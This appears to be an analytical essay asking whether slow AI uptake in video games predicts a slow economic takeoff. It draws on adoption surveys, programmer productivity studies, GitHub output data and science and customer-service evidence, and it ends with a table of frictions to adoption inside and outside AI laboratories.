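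The games industry is so small that whether it adopts AI in two years or in twenty makes no visible difference to world output. Steam's sales in 2025 were about 0.018% of the world economy. In the 2023 essay *Heretical thoughts on AI*, Dourado puts the whole media market at perhaps 2% of world output. If AI doubled the output of all media overnight, the world economy would grow by 2%, less than it does in an ordinary year. For media alone to double world output, it would have to become 51 times as large.

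Anyone who uses Dourado's figure to dismiss games also has to answer the essay's main argument, which uses the figure to show that AI will do little for growth. Dourado goes industry by industry and finds that the big ones are held back by problems software doesn't solve. Land-use rules hold back housing, and permits and lawsuits hold back energy projects. The cost of a clinical trial has risen from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient. Media was the one industry Dourado was sure AI would disrupt, because anyone can enter it without a permit.

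Even there, Dourado expected little benefit, because people already have more to watch and read than they can use. As a child in Portugal in the late 1980s, Dourado had two television channels and no internet. The amount of available material has since grown perhaps a millionfold, and another millionfold increase might change nothing. The large number of new games on Steam that few people play supports this view.

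The media industry is too small for games to matter much as a cause of growth, but the comparison with larger industries supports a slow economic takeoff. Dourado's essay is weakest where it treats AI as a successor to computers and smartphones, which helped people work but didn't do the work for them. An AI that could run a building site or plan a drug trial would remove some of the costs Dourado lists, though building projects would still need planning permission.

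### Change that builds up unused

When Dourado first tried online video around 1998, a clip of a surfer played at about one frame per second over a dial-up connection, and Dourado thought, "This is never going to work". Within a few years, faster processors and connections made online video ordinary. A delay like this can mislead anyone who measures progress by use, because the technology keeps improving while few people use it. When the missing piece arrives, people adopt the improved version all at once.

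Live-generated content stayed rare in games after the cost of dialogue fell sharply, so price probably isn't the main obstacle. Studios may instead need a product that handles the difficult parts for them, or a design they can copy. When a game does catch on, players can arrive within days, as they did for *Death by AI*.

A hit game that worked just as well on a model from 2023 or 2024 would be good evidence for stored-up change, because it would show that the ability had been there for years and only the design was new. A developer could test this by quietly switching some players to an older model. If those players lost interest, developers had been waiting for better AI, and nothing had been stored up.

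If many studios released working variants of one live-generated game within a year, that would also suggest the other obstacles had mostly gone. AI art, by comparison, took about two years to become common on Steam. *Fortnite* is a likely place for such rapid imitation, since its island makers can now use AI characters without building the technology themselves. Neither *Infinite Craft* nor *Death by AI* has so far been imitated that quickly and widely.

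The idea of stored-up change is hard to disprove, because its supporters can count every further year without a breakthrough as another year of storage. If Lantz is right that language models add little fun, there may be no change to release. Dourado's own example is also a problem for the idea. Online video became a large part of daily life, but Dourado adds that people would have been right to predict that it would not contribute meaningfully to economic growth.

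The amount stored also has to be enormous for its release to count as a fast takeoff. If ordinary growth is 3% a year, AI would have to raise world output 78% above what that growth would produce for the economy to double in four years, and about 94% above it to double in one. Even the surge in factory productivity that followed electrification did not come close to doubling world output in four years.

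For slow adoption to lead to a fast takeoff, industries would also have to realize their delayed gains at about the same time. If games changed suddenly in 2028, law in 2031 and hospitals in 2040, each change would look abrupt to people in that industry, but total output would rise fairly smoothly.

### Fast research in a slow economy

AI capabilities could take off quickly while the economy changes slowly, because the economic effects depend on what millions of firms and households decide to do, and not only on what happens in a few companies' data centres. If that happened, AI companies would use their strongest models mostly for their own research, and other firms would use older or smaller versions for memos, code and translation. Economic growth would stay close to 3% for years and unemployment would look normal. Most new games on Steam might contain AI art, but their non-player characters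 would still speak scripted lines.

Parts of this are already true in 2026. According to the newsletter Import AI, economists at the University of Virginia, Anthropic and the Bank of Canada valued the American "AI economy" at about $250 billion in 2025, growing by roughly 2,600% a year after adjusting for quality. They found that conventional GDP statistics miss most of this growth, partly because of how they treat falling prices. If the price of a given ability falls 13-fold in a year, as Roodman and Bye estimate, customers who double their spending get 26 times as much of it. Ordinary statistics mostly capture the doubled spending, in a sector that was under 1% of the American economy.

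If AI research accelerated while economic output hardly moved, people outside the laboratories would have little warning. In the slow takeoff Christiano describes, the economy speeds up visibly while AI is still only moderately powerful, so voters and governments see the change before the most dangerous systems exist. Without that visible change, they would have to rely on evidence from inside the companies, such as METR's assessment, which contains redactions. Steady economic statistics and scripted game characters would not be good evidence that AI progress was slow.

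How long this combination could last depends on whether very capable AI can get around the obstacles that slow everyone else. Reed suggests that an AI company's best strategy may be to take over industries one at a time instead of waiting for established firms to buy its tools. In games, that could mean an AI-run studio that tests thousands of designs on real players and collects the records Reed says are missing. The studio would not need to retrain artists or persuade its staff, but it would still have to win players away from the old games that take up most of their time.

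## The points that decide between the two cases

Evidence from games alone can't settle whether AI's slow arrival there predicts a slow economic takeoff, because the two sides can agree on that evidence and still disagree about how games compare with other industries. Researchers now have enough data on software, science, customer service and business in general to test that comparison on four points: how favourable games are to AI, whether better models close the gap between what AI can do and how much people use it, whether wide use raises output, and which obstacles exist outside games.

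### Whether games are an easy case

The argument for a slow takeoff assumes that AI is easier to adopt in games than in most of the economy. This depends largely on whether the public has to accept the AI, how easily people can check its output and how much harm a mistake does. The table ranks six uses on each of these factors, with 1 the most favourable to AI. The ranks are rough judgements, and adjacent ranks could be reversed.

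| Use of AI | Public acceptance | Checking the output | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing software | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Stock images for advertisers and publishers | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Laboratory science | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Drug development | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Customer service | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Live game dialogue | 6 | 4 | 2 |

People who use an app never see its code, so programmers can adopt AI without asking the public. An art director can judge an image at a glance, while a new drug needs years of trials. Mistakes in live dialogue, such as an innkeeper swearing at the player, rarely harm anyone. Its weakest point is acceptance, because players come for pleasure and can play something else.

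AI uptake in several fields fits the ranking. Programmers adopted AI early and heavily. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) cites research on a stock-image marketplace where AI greatly increased supply and crowded out established sellers. At the other end of the ranking, Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that AI has solved open problems in mathematics but has not sped up drug discovery nearly as much. A computer can check a proof against formal rules, but researchers have to make a protein and test it in a living system.

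Customer service doesn't fit the claim that public resistance slows AI. *If GenAI provides support, customers want access to a human* (Davison, 2026) reports that 87% of 3,566 customers surveyed in early 2026 said a company using generative AI must let them reach a human. Yet the trade site CX Dive reports that customer service uses AI more than any other business function, with nearly five uses per department and about 13% of the budget. A company can put a chatbot in front of people who have already bought something and need help, but a game studio has to make people want to talk to its characters. Public resistance therefore slows AI most where customers can easily go elsewhere, as players can.

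The industry looks like an easy case for AI in making games, as opposed to playing them. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that the share of American firms using AI grew by 68% in the year to September 2025, a rate at which it doubles about every 16 months. The odds that a new Steam game discloses AI have doubled every eight to eleven months.

This favours the view that games are weak evidence about takeoff speed. The long lag is in live play, where games are an unusually hard case, and game makers adopted AI faster than American business did. The Census Bureau could test this, because its survey for *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* asked firms which business functions use AI. If firms in every industry adopt AI more slowly in functions that customers can avoid than in internal ones, the lag in live games reflects the difficulty of selling AI to the public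 and is weak evidence about the rest of the economy.

### Whether better models close the gap

If use counts as wide once half of the possible users have taken it up, scientists reached that point in about three years. Aiken et al. (2026) cite a worldwide survey in which 58% of researchers used AI tools in 2025, up from 37% in 2024. AI-made content reached half of new Steam games about four years after popular image generators arrived in 2022. Allen reports that 41% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs by November 2025. Firms are much further behind, with between 17% and 20% using AI from December 2025 to early May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Live-generated games are the furthest behind.

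These surveys count occasional users along with daily ones, but they show that adoption times vary widely, as the argument for a slow takeoff requires.

Software provides the clearest evidence that a better model can close a gap quickly. In early 2025, METR (2026) randomly chose which tasks experienced programmers could use AI on, and the tasks with AI took 19% longer. When METR repeated the experiment starting in August, ten of the same programmers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, although the plausible range runs from 38% less to 9% more.

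The new experiment was hard to interpret because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, even though it had slowed them down less than a year earlier. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, despite METR paying them $50 an hour. One said that going back felt like walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. The real speed-up is probably larger than the estimate because the missing tasks are the ones where AI helps most.

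Nothing that sudden has happened across firms. The share using AI barely moved in the five months to May 2026, even though the models improved. Firms' plans don't suggest a jump either. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that in the winter of 2025–26 firms expected the share to rise only from 18% to 22% within six months. Such plans deserve some trust, because around 9% of firms said at the start of 2025 that they would be using AI by the middle of the year, and the Federal Reserve (2026) found that they were right. If the share rose by four points every six months, half of American firms would be using AI around the end of 2029. Half of all employees would work at such firms sooner, because large firms are more likely to use AI. In the winter of 2025–26, 32% of employees already worked at firms using it.

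In November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking about AI used to produce goods or services and began asking about AI used in any business function. Joining the two series would therefore show a sudden jump in adoption that came only from the change in the question.

Better models therefore closed the gap within months in software, where the models' weakness was the obstacle. They have done much less for firms in general, and almost nothing for talking game characters. Software is the field that matters most for AI research, so its quick progress supports those who expect a fast capability takeoff, whatever happens in games. The slow spread among firms supports those who expect a slow economic takeoff. Data from Demirer and colleagues could help show whether the gap is shrinking, because they include the date on which each developer first used each generation of coding tool. The gap would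 be shrinking if each generation took less time than the last to reach half of developers.

### Whether wide use raises output

Programmers who use AI write far more code, but their software releases increase much less. Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each new user of an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, the last being agents that work unattended, saved changes to their code 180% more often, worked on 50% more projects and put out 30% more releases.

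As the tools have improved, a smaller share of the increase in saved changes has carried through to releases. Autocomplete, the earliest kind, raised saved changes by 36% and releases by 10%, a share of about 28%. With all three generations of tools, the increases were 180% and 30%, a share of 17%. Better tools still produce more software in total, but the people who do the later stages of the work limit output more.

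Demirer and colleagues express that limit as an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, a measure of how well extra code can substitute for human effort at the next stage. If the two have equal weight and human effort stays fixed, multiplying the amount of code by *c* multiplies output by ((*c*⁻³ + 1) ÷ 2)^(−1/3). Doubling the code raises output by 21%, and an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26%.

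Results inside companies are weaker still. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records from 718 firms up to March 2026 to compare firms that adopted AI coding tools early with those that adopted late or not at all. Coding agents raised the lines of code written by 30%. Any increase in finished tasks was too small to distinguish from zero, and the data rule out one of more than 12%. Reviewers took longer, left more comments and sent a larger share of changes back for revision. Agents had no measurable effect on total employment, and the data rule out a fall of more than 2.9%.

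New releases often go unused. Demirer and colleagues tracked four large marketplaces for apps and other software. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, but people's total use of new apps in the first three months after launch hasn't grown on any of the four. In research they cite, language models tripled the number of new books on Amazon between 2022 and 2025 while average quality fell. Steam, with its thousands of unplayed new games, is therefore typical of markets that AI has made easier to enter. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the new apps are bad or customers are slow to find them.

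Scientists report bigger benefits, with the same kind of limit. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech, combines 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models and a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which went back into research. In a 40-hour week, this would let someone do about 21% more work (7 ÷ 33). If a quarter of the saved time went on checking the AI's output, the gain would be about 15%. Hall reports that 46% of those who saved time spent more than a quarter of it on checking.

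That extra work is now waiting to be tested. About 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years to later stages, such as experiments and data collection, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested ideas. The survey recruited people through online panels, so it may include too many keen users of AI. It also didn't measure the quality of the ideas. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Codreanu says many of the ideas seem worth considering. But about half of the scientists said AI encouraged them to choose safer projects, so the backlog may be less valuable than its size suggests.

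AI companies' records suggest that scientists use AI most for work that isn't holding them back. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) reports that reading and writing account for over half of the average scientist's research messages to ChatGPT. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analyses 207,000 research sessions, most of them for data analysis and writing. The researchers Anthropic surveyed rated coming up with ideas and collecting data as more important, but used Claude little for either, according to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026).

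The same study models how much AI could increase research output in statistics and computer science. Output would roughly double with AI's present abilities and rise 15- or 16-fold if AI did every step that isn't physical. Anthropic's researchers present these as scenarios, not forecasts. The doubling is well above the gain of about a fifth implied by the scientists' survey. That survey covers all fields, including those that depend on laboratories, but part of the difference may be a real deployment gap. The ceiling is much lower in fields that need physical work. If experiments take up half of a project's time and AI can't shorten them, the project can't go more than twice as fast, however good the AI is.

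Few customer service departments have got the return they expected from AI. Gibson (2026), in *AI ROI falls short for customer service*, reports a Gartner survey of 275 managers in which only 4% had. Gartner (2026) also found that these departments' spending on AI had risen by 38% while their total budgets rose by 2%. If AI now takes 13% of the budget, as CX Dive reports, spending on everything else has fallen by only about 2%. Staff is normally the largest cost, so AI can't have replaced many employees yet. AI may replace more of them, since 31% of service managers told Gartner in an earlier survey that they had made or were planning AI-driven layoffs of front-line staff.

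Effects of this size would be hard to see in national statistics. Suppose every firm that uses AI raised its output by 12%, the largest increase in finished software consistent with Chen and Stratton's data. Those firms employ 32% of workers, so total output would rise by about 4% once, whereas doubling output in four years requires 19% growth every year.

On present evidence, this point favours a slow economic takeoff more clearly than any other. The strongest objection is that the data stop too early. Chen and Stratton's records end in March 2026, and MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* reports that the GitHub study's researchers expect improving AI to relieve the bottlenecks. Comparing output per hour across industries would be a good test. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*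 shows that information, professional services, education and finance lead in AI use nationally, while agriculture, transport and construction trail. If wide use raises output, output per hour should rise above its earlier trend in the leading industries but not in the trailing ones.

### Which obstacles exist outside games

Six frictions may hold back live models in games: cost, latency, liability, opposition, reorganisation and lack of fun. If a friction exists everywhere, the lag in games is a useful guide to the rest of the economy. If it also slows AI laboratories, it could affect the capability takeoff.

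**Cost** is an obstacle outside games too, but falling prices have mostly removed it, except for worlds generated during play. AI laboratories face it in another form, because they never have enough chips to run all the experiments they want. Codreanu told Gamble that computational fields move faster than biology because they can test ideas without leaving the computer, but that access to computing power and the price of large simulations still limit them. Cheaper models don't remove this limit, since researchers spend the savings on more experiments.

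**Latency** matters in live conversation, as much on a company's phone line as in a game, and faster models remove most of it. A two-second delay makes no difference to an agent that writes code overnight. Laboratories do have to wait for long training runs, but a faster chatbot doesn't shorten those.

**Liability** also applies outside games, and it is a bigger concern in medicine than in games. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but the company that ships it is still liable for the rest. For an AI laboratory, liability affects products far more than internal research.

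**Opposition** is partly peculiar to games, where many customers care how the art was made, though some workers in every industry fear for their jobs. Better models don't reliably reduce it, because the attitudes of game developers and core players soured over the same years in which the models got much better. Better output might end complaints about ugly art, but not complaints about replacing the artist. The situation at AI laboratories seems to be the opposite. The programmers in METR's experiment objected to working without AI, while most games professionals in the GamesIndustry.biz survey said they never used it.

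**Reorganisation** is the most general of the six and has the best evidence. In software and science it mostly means finding enough people to review code, run experiments and check results now that the earlier steps are quick. More capable models may take over some of this work. According to MIT Sloan, Demirer thinks AI can clear a bottleneck as long as the work doesn't depend on technical or institutional knowledge. Codreanu expects people to keep validating results, at least in the short and medium term.

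This is also the friction most likely to slow an AI laboratory, which is a software company that also has to review its code. Anthropic's staff report a twelvefold speed-up, while the pace of its models has doubled. The shortage of chips explains much of that gap, but the gap also resembles the one between saved changes and releases on GitHub. Even so, the finished output of ordinary software firms has grown by far less than a doubling.

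**Lack of fun** is an obstacle specific to games and perhaps other entertainment, since an AI laboratory doesn't need its research to be fun. Better models could supply a game master's judgement, but not the simple, fixed rules that Lantz thinks fun needs.

So the main frictions that games share with the rest of the economy are liability and reorganisation. Both are likely to be worse in hospitals and banks, which supports the case for a slow economic takeoff. Only reorganisation and the price of computing matter much inside an AI laboratory, so games remain a poor guide to the capability takeoff.

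*Fortnite* is a test of how much of the lag in games comes from obstacles specific to games. Epic already handles most of the technical work for its island makers, so if players still ignore islands with talking AI characters a year or two from now, the likely causes are opposition to AI and lack of fun, and the lag is a poor guide to other industries. If such islands do well, the earlier delay came mostly from obstacles that other industries also face.

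| Friction | Do better or cheaper models remove it? | Would it slow an AI laboratory? |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Mostly, for text; not yet for generated worlds | Yes, as a shortage of chips for experiments |
| Latency | Mostly | Hardly, though long training runs take time |
| Liability | Partly; the company still answers for the remaining errors | Little, while the model stays in-house |
| Opposition | No, except for complaints about quality | Little; programmers want the tools |
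| Reorganisation | Partly, if AI takes over reviewing and checking | Yes, but less than in other firms |
| Lack of fun | Unknown | No |
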